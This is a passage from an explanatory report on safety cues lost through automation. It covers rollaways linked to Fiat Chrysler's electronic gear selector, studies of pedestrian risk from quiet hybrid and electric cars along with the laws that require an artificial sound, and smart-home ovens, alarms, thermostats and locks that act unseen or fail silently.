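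Fiat Chrysler's American arm blamed the drivers in its chronology of the recall (FCA US, 2018). It gave the cause as the driver's "decision" to get out with the engine running, without confirming that the car was in park or setting the parking brake. It also correctly pointed out that neither it nor NHTSA had found a mechanical or electronic defect in the lever. But the drivers NHTSA interviewed thought they had already put the car in park.

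The company filed the recall on April 22, 2016, before its software remedy was ready. In May it wrote to owners, telling them always to look for the "P" on the display or the knob and to apply the parking brake. On June 19 the actor Anton Yelchin died in Los Angeles when his 2015 Grand Cherokee crushed him in an apparent rollaway. Five days later the company began telling Grand Cherokee owners that the remedy was ready. NHTSA wrote that the death might be related to the alleged defect. The Cars.com article *NHTSA Probe Into FCA's Electronic Shifter Tallies 68 injuries, 266 crashes* reported that the agency did not include the death in its totals.

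### How automatic park works

Fiat Chrysler had already restored the old cue in new cars by switching to a lever that stays in the selected gear, starting with the 2015 Charger and 300 and the 2016 Grand Cherokee. The recalled cars kept the monostable lever but got an automatic safeguard called AutoPark, which covers three situations.

| What the driver does | When AutoPark acts | What the car does |
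|---|---|---|
| Presses the button to stop the engine, believing the car is in park | The speed is 1.2 mph or less | Shifts to park and stops the engine |
| Gets out with the engine running, believing the car is in park | The car is not in park, the speed is 1.2 mph or less, the seat belt is unbuckled, the driver's door is open and nobody is pressing the brake | Shifts to park |
| Requests park while the car is moving too fast | The speed falls to 1.2 mph or less within five seconds | Shifts to park |

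When a driver gets out with the engine running, the software receives no command and has to infer that they are leaving. No single condition is enough to show this. A driver reversing into a tight space may open the door to see the kerb, but will probably keep the belt on. A driver at a drive-through window may unbuckle to reach a wallet but keep the door shut. A foot on the brake means the driver is still controlling the car.

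While Fiat Chrysler was still building cars with the monostable lever, it already had a similar safeguard in a smaller Jeep, the 2014 Cherokee. The feature, called Safehold, applied an electric parking brake if the car was at a standstill, the seat belt was unbuckled, the door was open and the driver was pressing neither pedal. Because Safehold worked on the brake, it didn't need an electronic gear selector.

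Before the recall, cars with the monostable lever had only designed warnings to alert a driver who had not shifted into park. When the driver opened the door, a chime sounded and a message appeared on the dashboard. Fiat Chrysler acknowledged in its recall filing that some drivers got out despite these warnings.

Warnings can fail partly because drivers have so little time to notice them. Sean Kane, the president of Safety Research & Strategies, told WWLP's *I-Team* that a car has about one second to alert the driver before they step out. In that second, the driver has to notice the chime and distinguish it from the ones for an open door or an unfastened belt. A driver who has already turned away from the dashboard won't see the warning message.

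A warning and an automatic safeguard can use the same sensors. Some Toyota hybrids record each time the driver gets out when the car isn't in park. They detect this from the gear, the speed, the seat belt and the door, and respond with a message and a quiet tone. Safety Research & Strategies argues that Toyota could have used the same information to apply the parking brake.

Ram's manual for its 2020 pickup describes AutoPark as a back-up that drivers should not rely on. On the 2022 model, AutoPark doesn't work in the low range of four-wheel drive, according to the manual from Mopar, the company's parts and service brand. The driver gets a message and a chime instead, but the chime stops when they close the door, even if the truck is still out of park. A driver used to AutoPark may be less likely to check the gear, which could be dangerous in low range.

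### Results after the recall

The best evidence that automatic park works comes from a different Fiat Chrysler selector, a rotary dial used in the Ram 1500 pickup and the Dodge Durango. NHTSA began investigating it in December 2016 and counted 684 crashes, 149 injuries and one death among 1.28 million vehicles. That is more than twice as many crashes as with the monostable lever, although this investigation covered more vehicles and lasted seven years. The company added automatic park through a voluntary service campaign.

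NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, reports that the update reduced the number of rollaways and that complaints fell significantly. Complaints might have fallen anyway as publicity faded and owners learned to use the dial. But the agency also examined updated vehicles that had still rolled away, and found that their failure rate was similar to that of other vehicles, as were the causes, such as slippery surfaces and broken parts. If the update had not worked, their failure rate would probably have remained higher.

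The result should apply at least roughly to the monostable lever, since AutoPark responds to the driver getting out and does not depend on the selector's shape. The known problem with that recall was that some 2015 Grand Cherokees might have missed a software update, and FCA US reopened it for them in May 2018. AutoPark still worked in these cars, but the driver might be unable to switch off the engine when the car was out of park at less than 5 mph.

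### Rollaway protection in new cars

In 2017 Consumer Reports started deducting points from cars that did not automatically shift to park or apply the parking brake when the driver switched off the engine or opened the door with it running. More than 50 vehicles lost points for this or for confusing selectors. Consumer Reports later wrote that all new vehicles with electronic selectors had rollaway protection, and credited its own scoring. Some carmakers did add the feature soon after losing points, including Toyota on the Prius, though the Fiat Chrysler recall must also have given them a reason to act.

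In 2024, Safety Research & Strategies found that few cars had rollaway protection that worked in every gear, with the engine on or off, when the driver got out. It had earlier listed several makers, including BMW, Mercedes and Volvo, whose systems did not always work in neutral, apparently so that the car could roll through a car wash or be towed. But a driver can knock the selector into neutral by accident.

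These assessments can both be right, because Consumer Reports was describing cars with electronic selectors and counted a car as protected even if its system had some gaps. A car can also have a start button and a mechanical gear lever. The computer can't shift such a car into park, so it would have to use an electric parking brake. By 2024, 26 of the 30 best-selling models in the US offered such a brake, at least as an option.

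Software updates can sometimes add rollaway protection to cars already on the road. In 2024 Kia recalled nearly half a million Telluride SUVs because a badly fitted driveshaft could let them roll even in park. Kia estimated that only 1 percent had the fault, but its update made every recalled car apply the parking brake if the driver opened the door while stopped in any gear.

Consumer Reports required 2026 cars to pass a rollaway test to earn any safety rating above "Basic". According to its *Car Safety Guide* (2026), the test checks whether a car can roll after the driver switches it off without shifting to park. That would not cover the Connecticut driver's situation when she got out, because her engine was still running.

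US law does not require such protection. A 2019 Senate bill would have required a rollaway standard, but the 2021 infrastructure law only directed NHTSA to study the technology and report to Congress. The report was due in November 2022, and the agency was still working on it in 2024.

### Deaths and injuries from rollaways

NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2024) estimates that unattended rolling vehicles killed 210 people outside the vehicle and injured 1,435 in the US in 2021. From 2017 to 2021, they killed an average of 163 people and injured 1,545 a year. These figures cover all vehicles, including those with metal keys and ordinary gear levers, so they don't show how many of the deaths involved electronic controls. They also don't separate drivers' mistakes from mechanical failures.

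The estimated deaths rose from 84 in 2017 to 210 in 2021, which Safety Research & Strategies describes as an upward trend. But the estimates are based on a small number of recorded cases. Many deaths on driveways and other private property never enter NHTSA's records, so the agency multiplies the recorded deaths by an adjustment factor. In 2021 the factor for people outside the vehicle was 12.34, so the 210 deaths represent about 17 recorded ones, and three more records would have added 37 deaths to the estimate. With so few cases, some of the rise could be chance, and if automatic park reduced deaths, the reduction would be hard to detect.

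## Quiet electric vehicles and pedestrians

An electric car makes so little noise at low speed that people on foot may not hear it coming. Pedestrians use engine noise to decide when to cross a road or step aside, and blind pedestrians rely on it. When hybrid cars were new, the National Federation of the Blind, a US advocacy group, warned that they were dangerously quiet. Governments in the US and Europe now require electric and hybrid cars to make an artificial sound at low speed.

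Electric cars are quiet because of their motors, not because a task has been automated. The driver still steers, brakes and looks out for pedestrians, as in a petrol car. The cue is also lost to pedestrians rather than to the driver. A driver who forgets to switch off a silent hybrid at least chose the car and could have read its manual, whereas a pedestrian behind a reversing electric car had no say in the choice and gets no warning that the usual sound will be missing.

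### Engine noise and tyre noise

Most of the noise of a car in town comes from its engine and tyres. According to *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles*, the engine is louder at low speed and the tyres are louder above about 30 km/h (19 mph). An electric motor removes the engine noise but not the tyre noise, so an electric car sounds much like a petrol car at 50 km/h but can be nearly silent at walking pace. Hybrids have the same problem when they run on the battery, as they often do at low speed. Road surfaces designed to reduce tyre noise can make both electric and petrol cars harder to hear.

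A pedestrian's warning time is the distance at which they first hear a car divided by the car's speed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone on a quiet street can hear a petrol car from 20 metres away and an electric car from 5 metres, with both cars approaching at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second. The petrol car gives about 7 seconds of warning and the electric car 1.8 seconds. Crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide at 1.2 metres per second takes 2.9 seconds, so a blind pedestrian who heard nothing and stepped out could still be in the lane when the electric car arrived.

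A car has to be audible from about 8 metres at 10 km/h and 16 metres at 20 km/h to give the full 2.9 seconds. An artificial sound should therefore carry further as the car speeds up. Tyre noise helps, but background noise shortens the distance at which people can hear any car.

### NHTSA's studies of hybrids

*Incidence of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles* (Hanna, 2009), a study for NHTSA, was the first large comparison of how often hybrid and petrol cars hit pedestrians. Hanna used police reports from 12 states and compared hybrid Toyotas and Hondas with similar petrol models, so that differences in body shape and tyres would not distort the result. Of the 8,387 hybrids that had crashed, 77 (0.9 percent) had hit a pedestrian, compared with 0.6 percent of the petrol cars that had crashed.

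Hybrids and petrol cars had almost the same rate when going straight, but when they were slowing, reversing, parking or moving off, 1.2 percent of the hybrids' crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with 0.6 percent for petrol cars. This pattern would be expected if quietness were the cause, but the hybrid figure is based on only 17 crashes involving pedestrians. At the petrol cars' rate there would have been about eight.

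NHTSA repeated the analysis twice with more data. *Incidence Rates of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles* (Wu, Austin and Chen, 2011) added four states and further years. NHTSA's *Updated Analysis of Pedestrian and Pedalcyclist Crashes With Hybrid Vehicles* (2017) extended the data to 2011 and included every make of hybrid. All three studies give their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.4 means that the odds that a crash involved a pedestrian were 40 percent higher for hybrids than for petrol cars.

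| Study | Hybrids that hit a pedestrian | Odds ratio, all crashes | Odds ratio, low-speed manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 77 | 1.40 | 2.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 186 | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| NHTSA (2017) | 420 | 1.20 | 1.52 |

The ratios shrank as the samples grew, but the studies also included different cars and manoeuvres. For example, the 2017 update counted turning as a low-speed manoeuvre, and Hanna did not. The update's low-speed result is much harder to attribute to chance than Hanna's, because 216 hybrids hit pedestrians, compared with about 143 expected at the petrol cars' rate.

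Besides quietness and chance, where the cars were driven could explain the results. None of the three studies had data on how far the cars had been driven, so they compared pedestrian crashes with other crashes. A hybrid driven mostly around town will encounter more pedestrians than a petrol car driven mostly on motorways, so a larger share of its crashes will involve them, even if both cars are equally easy to hear.

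Some of the detailed results fit this explanation better than they fit quietness. At low speed, Wu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.14 for the Honda Civic hybrid against the petrol Civic, compared with 1.54 for the Toyota Prius against the petrol Corolla. The Prius can run on its battery alone, but NHTSA noted in 2017 that the Civic hybrid's engine keeps running during low-speed manoeuvres. If silence were the whole problem, the Civic hybrid should have been about as safe as the petrol Civic. When NHTSA later moved the Honda hybrids into the petrol group, the overall ratio hardly changed.

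The results for cyclists are also hard to explain by quietness. In the 2017 update, hybrids had an odds ratio of 1.51 for hitting cyclists in all crashes and 1.46 in low-speed manoeuvres. If cyclists were at risk because they couldn't hear the cars, the low-speed ratio should have been higher. Hybrids may have been driven where there were more bicycles.

In cities of more than 600,000 people, hybrids and petrol cars had nearly identical pedestrian crash rates overall. Hybrids did worse at low speed, with an odds ratio of 1.21, but that difference could be due to chance. Elsewhere the low-speed ratio was 1.63. The difference may be smaller in big cities because they are loud enough to drown out petrol cars too. Adjusting for city size, manoeuvre and vehicle age together lowered the overall ratio only slightly, from 1.20 to about 1.17.

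Even if quietness caused the whole difference in crash rates between hybrids and petrol cars, it accounted for few injuries at the time. NHTSA calculated that lowering hybrids' crash rate to that of petrol cars would have prevented 17 percent of the hybrids' pedestrian crashes but only 0.2 percent of all pedestrian crashes, because few hybrids were on the road. Any crashes caused by quietness would increase as quiet cars became more common.

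### British casualties per mile driven

Two British studies divided pedestrian casualties by miles driven, which is a better way to compare risks. Both used STATS19, the official database of road collisions reported to the police, but they reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Edwards, Moore and Higgins (2024), in *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero*, found that electric and hybrid cars, counted together, injured 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles from 2013 to 2017, a little over twice the rate of 2.40 for petrol and diesel cars. The rate was about three times that of petrol and diesel cars in urban areas, but there was no clear difference in rural areas. The researchers suggested that background noise in towns makes quiet cars harder to hear. The rural result also fits the fact that cars on country roads usually go fast enough for their tyres to be louder than their engines.

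Wadud (2025), in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, separated battery cars from hybrids and focused on 2019 to 2023. Battery cars had almost the same casualty rate as petrol and diesel cars (ratio 0.99, 95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.08), while hybrids had twice the rate.

| Pedestrian casualties per billion miles, from Wadud | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 | Change |
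|---|---|---|---|
| Battery electric cars | 137.2 | 57.8 | −58% |
| Hybrids | 201.6 | 120.1 | −40% |
| Petrol and diesel cars | 73.6 | 58.9 | −20% |

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Edwards and colleagues' result is almost entirely about hybrids. In 2017 Britain had ten times as many hybrids as battery cars. By Wadud's count, battery cars injured about 150 pedestrians from 2014 to 2018, while hybrids injured about 2,600. Both studies found that hybrids had at least twice the casualty rate of petrol cars. In Wadud's earlier figures, battery cars also had a higher rate, though it varied widely from year to year because there were so few casualties. Wadud also found that battery cars no longer had a higher rate once they became common.

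Hybrids may look dangerous partly because so many of them are taxis. Wadud notes that a taxi covers three to four times the distance of a typical private car, mostly in towns, but the study assumed that hybrids covered the average distance. Underestimating their mileage makes their casualty rate too high. This can't easily explain the whole gap with petrol cars, because hybrids would have had to travel about twice as far as Wadud assumed to match the petrol rate, which would require at least a third of them to be taxis. Driving in crowded places, quietness, or both could explain the rest.

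Edwards and colleagues tried to account for city driving by estimating urban and rural mileage separately, and still found a large gap in urban areas. However, urban areas include both quiet suburbs and city centres where taxis wait among crowds. Their mileage figures came from the National Travel Survey, which asks households about their journeys and may have missed many of the miles taxis drive for work. They also acknowledged that younger drivers, who crash more, might be more likely to own electric cars.

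The mileage estimates differ greatly. Edwards and colleagues' rate for petrol and diesel cars is 24 casualties per billion miles, about a third of Wadud's figure for nearly the same years. This is partly because police records did not show the engine type for 24 percent of the casualties. Edwards and colleagues left these out of their main analysis, while Wadud divided them proportionally among the three types of car. But when Edwards and colleagues counted all of them as petrol or diesel, their rate rose only to 32. Since both studies drew casualties from the same database, most of the remaining difference must come from mileage, and Edwards and colleagues' total must be more than double Wadud's. Whichever total is wrong, the comparison between types of car still holds if the error affects every type equally, but nobody has shown that it does.

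Wadud's mileage figure for battery cars is also uncertain. It comes from odometer readings taken at annual roadworthiness tests, which British cars first need at three years old. By the end of 2023 there were 806,000 battery cars, up from 292,000 two years earlier, so most were probably too new to have had a test.

Quietness may still put pedestrians at risk even if battery and petrol cars have equal casualty rates. Battery cars are newer on average and more likely to brake automatically for a pedestrian. That should give them a lower rate, but the missing engine noise may have cancelled out the benefit. Many of them also had an artificial sound by then. Wadud's result therefore applies to battery cars as people actually used them, and it can't isolate the effect of quietness.

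Neither study provides much evidence about blind people. Crash records do not usually note whether a pedestrian could see, and Hanna also gave this as a limitation of the American data. Casualty counts also omit blind people who lose some independence because they stop walking along streets where they can't hear the cars.

### A Belgian claim that electric cars are 55 percent more dangerous

In August 2026 the Belgian road-safety institute Vias reported that 42 percent of crashes involving an electric car also involved a pedestrian or cyclist, compared with 27 percent for all vehicles. Charcosset (2026) reported this under the headline *Accidents : les voitures électriques 55% plus dangereuses pour les piétons* ("Accidents: electric cars 55% more dangerous for pedestrians"). The 55 percent comes from dividing 42 by 27, but the headline's conclusion does not follow from that ratio.

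Pedestrians and cyclists can be involved in a larger share of one type of car's crashes even if that car is no more dangerous to them. Suppose an older type of car has 100 crashes over a certain distance, 27 of them with pedestrians or cyclists. A newer type with better automatic braking has the same 27 over the same distance but only 37 other crashes, so the share rises from 27 to 42 percent. Electric cars could also have a high share because people drive them more in towns. Results from other places are mixed. Wadud cites a Norwegian study in which a larger share of electric cars' crashes involved pedestrians, and a Virginia study that found no such difference.

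Vias may still be right that slow electric cars are too quiet. BRF's *E-Autos verursachen mehr Unfälle mit schwachen Verkehrsteilnehmern* reports that the institute gave this as one possible reason for its figures and criticised the large differences between carmakers' artificial sounds.

### Laws that require artificial sound

The US Congress passed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act in 2010, and the president signed it in January 2011. The act required the Department of Transportation to set a standard that would provide "a means of alerting blind and other pedestrians" to a vehicle. The crash evidence at the time consisted mainly of the 77 pedestrians in Hanna's data, but Congress had another reason to act. As Hanna explained, blind people use the sound of a vehicle to judge its speed and distance when they cross at junctions, so they would need that sound even if the crash rates were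 equal.

NHTSA proposed the resulting standard, FMVSS 141, in January 2013 (NHTSA, 2013), published the final rule almost four years later, in December 2016, and in 2020 gave carmakers six more months to comply. The standard requires hybrid and electric cars to make a sound at speeds up to 30 km/h, including when they are standing still but not in park. Because stationary cars must make a sound, a blind pedestrian can tell that a car waiting at the kerb might pull away.

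Europe's rules cover a narrower range of speeds. UN Regulation 138, an international standard for quiet vehicles, and the EU's own rules require a sound up to 20 km/h and in reverse, but not when the car is stationary. The EU and Britain applied the requirement to new models from July 2019, and the EU extended it to all new cars two years later. If tyre noise doesn't overtake engine noise until about 30 km/h, an electric car travelling at 25 km/h in Europe may legally be harder to hear than a petrol car.

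Early versions of the European and UN rules let carmakers fit a switch that paused the warning sound. Later versions banned the switch because it gave the driver quiet at the risk of people outside the car. The US standard also bars carmakers from letting drivers turn the sound off.

Carmakers also wanted drivers to have a choice of sounds. NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2019) proposed allowing several in each car if each met the standard. The agency dropped the idea in its 2022 final rule for lack of supporting data. Drivers would probably have chosen sounds they liked, and the experiment with robots suggests that such sounds can be harder to locate. Pedestrians would also have had to recognise more kinds of sound as a car.

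The Belgian figures have revived this question in Europe. Vias wants regulators to raise the required volume at speeds up to 10 km/h. Business AM's *Geluidswaarschuwingen van elektrische voertuigen onvoldoende om kwetsbare weggebruikers te beschermen* (2026) reports a call to standardise both frequency and volume to protect people with impaired sight. If all electric cars sounded similar, blind pedestrians would have to learn only one sound.

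### Whether the added sound has reduced injuries

The best available evidence is Wadud's comparison of casualty rates in the five years before 2019 and the five years from 2019 on. Rates fell for every type of car, but much further for battery cars and hybrids than for petrol and diesel cars, which did not get an artificial sound. Wadud concluded that the new rule had probably contributed, but warned that the data could not establish this firmly.

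The timing gives some reason to doubt that the rule caused the fall in casualty rates. The rule took effect halfway through 2019 and at first covered only new models, so its effect should have built up slowly as those models replaced older cars. Instead, the casualty rate for battery cars fell from 132 per billion miles in 2018 to 84 in 2019 and 57 in 2020, then stayed at about that level. It had already fallen from 329 to 121 between 2014 and 2016, before any such rule existed. For hybrids, the largest drop came in 2020, when the pandemic emptied city centres and presumably kept many taxis off the road.

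A better test would compare slow and fast collisions. In Britain, the artificial sound stops at about 12 mph, so if it works, casualties from slow-moving electric cars should fall more than those from fast electric cars or slow petrol cars. Wadud proposed a similar comparison once the data become available. Researchers could also compare cars of the same model built just before and just after the carmaker added the sound, which would largely remove differences in braking systems and buyers.

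### The objection to adding noise

Quiet is one of the benefits of electric cars, and adding an artificial sound reduces it. The sound mainly disturbs people who live beside slow streets, car parks and junctions. They may hear it hundreds of times a day, mostly when no pedestrian needs it. On faster roads it adds almost no disturbance, because the car stops making it once the tyres are loud enough.

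The National Federation of the Blind argues for sound because blind pedestrians have no good substitute for it. A sighted person who can't hear a car can look for it. The federation has also raised this concern outside the US. According to a UNECE report, its expert drew NHTSA's study of hybrids to the attention of the UN body's working party on noise, which develops international vehicle rules. That study is a weaker argument than the federation's point about crossing the road, because there are doubts about what caused the difference it found.

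A blind person at a kerb needs to know whether a car is coming before stepping out. Automatic braking can prevent a collision without making any noise, but it does not provide that information. Depending on strangers' cars to stop themselves would also be a poor way to cross roads.

Improving the sound, instead of just making it louder, can partly reconcile the two sides. A sound that people can easily recognise and locate might work at a lower volume. Raising the volume only at speeds up to 10 km/h, as Vias suggests, would add noise when the car itself is quietest. Neither change would satisfy people whose bedrooms overlook a car park.

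### Tesla's external speaker and other failures

When a car's pedestrian warning comes from a speaker, software can interfere with it. In December 2020, a Tesla software update introduced Boombox, a feature that let drivers play ready-made or custom sounds to people outside. Boombox used the same external speaker as the pedestrian warning and worked while the car was moving.

NHTSA asked Tesla about the feature three weeks later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-063* (2022) describes a year of questions and meetings in which the company maintained that its cars met the standard, before agreeing to recall 578,607 of them. Tesla acknowledged in the report that Boombox could be seen as obscuring the required sound, but argued that it could also make a car more noticeable. Music does make a car easier to hear, but a pedestrian may not realise that it is coming from a car, let alone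 one moving towards them. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

The remedy was another update, which disabled Boombox whenever the car was in drive, neutral or reverse. In April 2022 Tesla expanded the recall to cover Summon, which moves the car with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable Boombox* explains that the new software also turned Boombox off while Summon was in use. Pedestrians near a car using Summon can't rely on a driver to see them, so the warning sound matters even more.

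The repair reached nearly every car because owners did not have to visit a workshop. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-235* (2023) shows that 90 percent of the 594,894 cars in the expanded recall had the new software by July 2022, and more than 99 percent by October 2023. Tesla had also used remote updates to add Boombox to the cars.

A warning sound can also be missing from the start. In August 2026 the Chinese carmaker Chery recalled the Omoda E5 in New Zealand after discovering that nobody had activated the pedestrian warning on cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years, according to EVs & Beyond's *Omoda E5 recalled over silent pedestrian warning* (2026). Unlike a petrol car's engine noise, an electric car's warning sound can be switched off when the car leaves the factory. The driver may have no reason to notice, because the car still drives normally and the sound is meant for people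 outside.

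## Smart-home devices that act unseen or fail silently

Unlike an electric car, which can be hard to hear even for someone standing beside it, an internet-connected oven glows, hums and gives off heat like any other oven, but the person who switched it on may be asleep upstairs or at work. People mainly operate smart-home devices such as ovens, locks and thermostats either by sending a remote command through a phone or voice assistant, or by setting up a routine, a stored instruction that runs at a certain time or when a sensor detects something. Either way, the device may act where nobody can see, hear or smell the effects.

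People usually know when they have sent a remote command, but a routine can run long after the person who wrote it has forgotten it, and others in the house may never have known it existed.

### Switching on an oven from a phone

Suppose someone on a bus uses a phone to heat the oven at home to 200°C. In the kitchen, they would have had several safety cues, roughly in this order:

- Before touching the control, they could have seen a tea towel on top of the oven, or opened the door and found last night's baking tray.
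- They would have felt the knob turn and seen the light come on, so they would have known the oven was on.
- Over the next few minutes they would have heard the fan and the metal ticking as it expanded, and felt the warmth.
- If something had started to burn, they would probably have smelled it before there was much smoke.

An app can replace some of these cues by showing the temperature, and some ovens have an internal camera that shows the food. But the camera won't show the tea towel, and the owner has to think to look. Losing the first cue may matter most, because it is the only one that comes before the oven gets hot.

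### June ovens that heated up overnight

The June was a countertop oven with a camera and a phone app. The Verge reported that at least three of them heated to 400°F (about 200°C) or more overnight in 2019. A security camera recorded one lighting up an empty kitchen at about 2:30 a.m., four hours before its owner woke up and noticed. Another ran at 425°F for four and a half hours and burned potatoes its owner had forgotten to take out. He wrote that he might not have found out without the potatoes. The third owner's phone woke her at 6:30 a.m. with a message that the oven was ready to cook.

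The owners weren't sure what had happened. June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, said customers had started the ovens by accident, for example by tapping something in the app. The company's support staff attributed one case to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. If June was right, the mistake was an ordinary one, but someone who makes it on a conventional oven has to be standing in front of the oven and would probably see the light come on.

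None of the owners reported a fire, but an oven can ignite food or grease left inside it, or paper towels left too close.

June changed the app so that starting the oven took more taps. According to The Verge's *June will immediately change its app interface*, it also planned two oven updates for September 3. One would let owners disable remote preheating, which would stay on by default. The other would turn off the heat after 30 minutes if the oven detected no food inside, and would send a notification first. June had originally planned the shut-off for the following year. In The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating*, Van Horn said that most customers really liked remote preheating.

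The shut-off would have helped the first owner, whose wife had taken a pie out of the oven before bed, but not the man with the potatoes, whose oven had food in it. Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019) points out that the wrong meal could have started a fire, so the safeguard did not cover the more dangerous situation. The extra taps made accidental taps less likely but did not address misheard voice commands.

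### The smoke alarm that a wave could silence

The Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, went on sale in November 2013 with a feature called Nest Wave. If burnt toast set off the alarm, the owner could silence it by waving an arm nearby. This addressed the problem that nuisance alarms tempt people to take the battery out.

In laboratory tests, Nest's engineers found that someone might activate the feature by accident. Chief executive Tony Fadell wrote that this "could delay an alarm going off if there was a real fire", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing safety fears, Nest will halt sales of its Protect smoke alarm*. Nest stopped selling the alarm in April 2014, and Digital Trends reported that the company insisted this was not a recall. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall the next month. Its notice, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair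 Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), covered about 440,000 units and described the hazard as activity near the alarm during a fire.

The cue at risk was the alarm itself, a signal designed to warn people. People rarely press a button on a ceiling alarm without realising, because it takes some effort. But a person hurrying around in a fire might make a movement like a wave and unknowingly delay the alarm for everyone asleep in the house.

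Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage. It fixed the problem with a software update that disabled Nest Wave. The update reached alarms automatically if their owners had connected them to the internet and linked them to a Nest account. Other owners had to find out about the recall and connect their alarms.

### Thermostats that stopped in winter

In January 2016, some Nest thermostats shut down during cold weather. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprinted New York Times column by Nick Bilton, describes how a crying baby woke his family at 4 a.m. Bilton had set the thermostat to 70°F (21°C), but the baby's room was 64°F (18°C) and the thermostat was off.

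A software update in December had introduced a fault that drained the battery. Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers said the fault took about two weeks to appear. It affected all three generations of the thermostat, according to 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016). The number of homes that went cold is unclear. Bilton wrote of "an untold number of customers", while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, described those affected as "a select few".

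A heating failure is hard to notice, especially at night, because the house cools slowly and a sleeping family is unlikely to realize that the boiler has gone quiet. A thermostat with a flat battery can't send an alert, so the warning has to come from something else, such as a company server that detects when the thermostat stops reporting or a separate thermometer with its own alarm.

Bilton worried about elderly people, babies and burst pipes, but reported no injuries or damage. Nest said it had fixed the fault for 99.5 percent of its customers. Some of them had to follow a nine-step procedure that included taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it with a USB cable. One customer discovered the fault while travelling and was too far away to follow the procedure.

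### Locks that report success

A device can also fail while reporting that it has worked. Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Lock Lessons from the Field* describes a lock that beeped and reported "unlocked" although the end of its bolt was still caught in the frame. Some smart locks run the motor for a set time and then treat the bolt as moved, without checking its position.

In another case from the same article, a warped door frame was pressing on the bolt. Anyone using the key could feel the resistance, but the motor was strong enough to overcome it, and the app showed no fault. Like the autopilot in Norman's example, the motor would keep hiding the fault as the warping got worse.

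### Injury data and benefits

None of the reports on the June ovens, the Nest alarm or the Nest thermostats describes an injury, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than for keyless cars. But this doesn't show that smart-home devices are safe, because owners can only report what they notice. One owner knew his oven had been on because of the potatoes. The June reports also came from a private Facebook group with just over 2,000 members, and owners outside it may have had similar experiences. If an oven caused a fire, investigators would have to find out how someone had switched it on before they could count the case.

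Internet connections also give people cues they would otherwise lack. A conventional smoke alarm in an empty house may alert nobody, but a connected one can message the owner, who can call the fire service. According to the Australian consumer group CHOICE, smart oven features include phone alerts for an oven left on or a door left open. Some owners can then turn the oven off from work. Judging the overall effect of remote control on fires would require good data on both the fires it causes and those it prevents.

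### Whether residents can tell why a device acted

In *Locked or Not?*, Yarosh and Zave (2017) asked people to predict whether a smart lock would be locked in various situations, such as when a resident has driven home with a carload of shopping and is still carrying bags indoors five minutes later. The lock had four automatic features that could conflict, and three rules that decided which took priority. Yarosh reports in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* that nobody answered all the questions correctly and that a lawyer came closest.

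Guessing between "locked" and "unlocked" would give about 50 percent wrong answers, so 87 percent suggests that most participants shared a mistaken assumption. Yarosh's explanation is that people expect a smart lock to err towards keeping the door locked. This assumption is risky because a resident who makes it may not check a door that is unlocked. However, the participants were reasoning from written rules, and at home they could have tried the handle.

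Many smart homes run on if-then rules that residents write themselves, such as "if it starts raining, then turn the lights blue". *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tested 153 people on ready-made rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of fault. Most kinds of fault made it harder for participants to predict what the rule would do.

Repairing a faulty rule is even harder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, gave 30 people five faulty sets of rules in a simulated 3-D home. Ten of them had to repair the rules by hand. Five of the ten succeeded completely on the easiest task, and at most two did on each of the other four.

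One of the faulty rules opened a blind whenever the brightness fell below a set level, even when the residents were asleep. Some participants tried to fix this by adding a rule that closed the blind at 10 p.m. But that rule acts only at that moment. If the brightness falls below the level at 11 p.m., perhaps because someone turns off a lamp, the first rule opens the blind again. The correct repair was to stop the first rule from acting when it was dark outside. Four of the ten participants did not realise that the house had an outdoor light sensor.

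The other 20 participants used one of two software tools that suggested repairs. With the first, they marked the mistakes on a timeline of what the devices had done. The second inferred the mistakes from what residents had corrected by hand, such as a light they had switched off right after it came on. Both tools helped, but in the two tasks where the residents were away or asleep when the fault happened, only the timeline gave a statistically clear improvement. In one of these tasks, a door stayed open all night and the residents found it the next morning. Software that learns from people's corrections will tend to miss mistakes that nobody sees.

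These participants knew that something was wrong and had been asked to find it, whereas real residents often don't know there is a problem. However, the participants hadn't written the rules themselves, and people may understand their own rules better.

Residents can also misread a device that has stopped working. *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, by He, Martinez and colleagues, reports a 2018 survey of 72 smart-device owners, 25 of whom had had frustrating experiences because of a power cut or network failure. One described a relative who was out of town when her outdoor cameras went dark. Fearing that someone had tampered with them, she asked the participant to check the house, but the cause was a power cut. People who are used to power cuts may make the opposite mistake and ignore a camera that a burglar has disconnected. The paper proposes that companies' servers should detect lost connections,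 work out the likely cause and tell the owner.

### What safety standards require for remote operation

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes appliance safety standards used in many countries. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to the general standard, defines remote operation as control by a command that someone can give "out of sight of the appliance", including by sound or over a network. For appliances that could be dangerous when operated this way, it has four main requirements:

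- A person must first set a control on the appliance to remote operation, and the appliance must show that it is in this mode.
- The user must set how long the appliance will run before it starts, unless it stops by itself at the end of a cycle. The amendment gives ovens as an example of an appliance that needs a set time.
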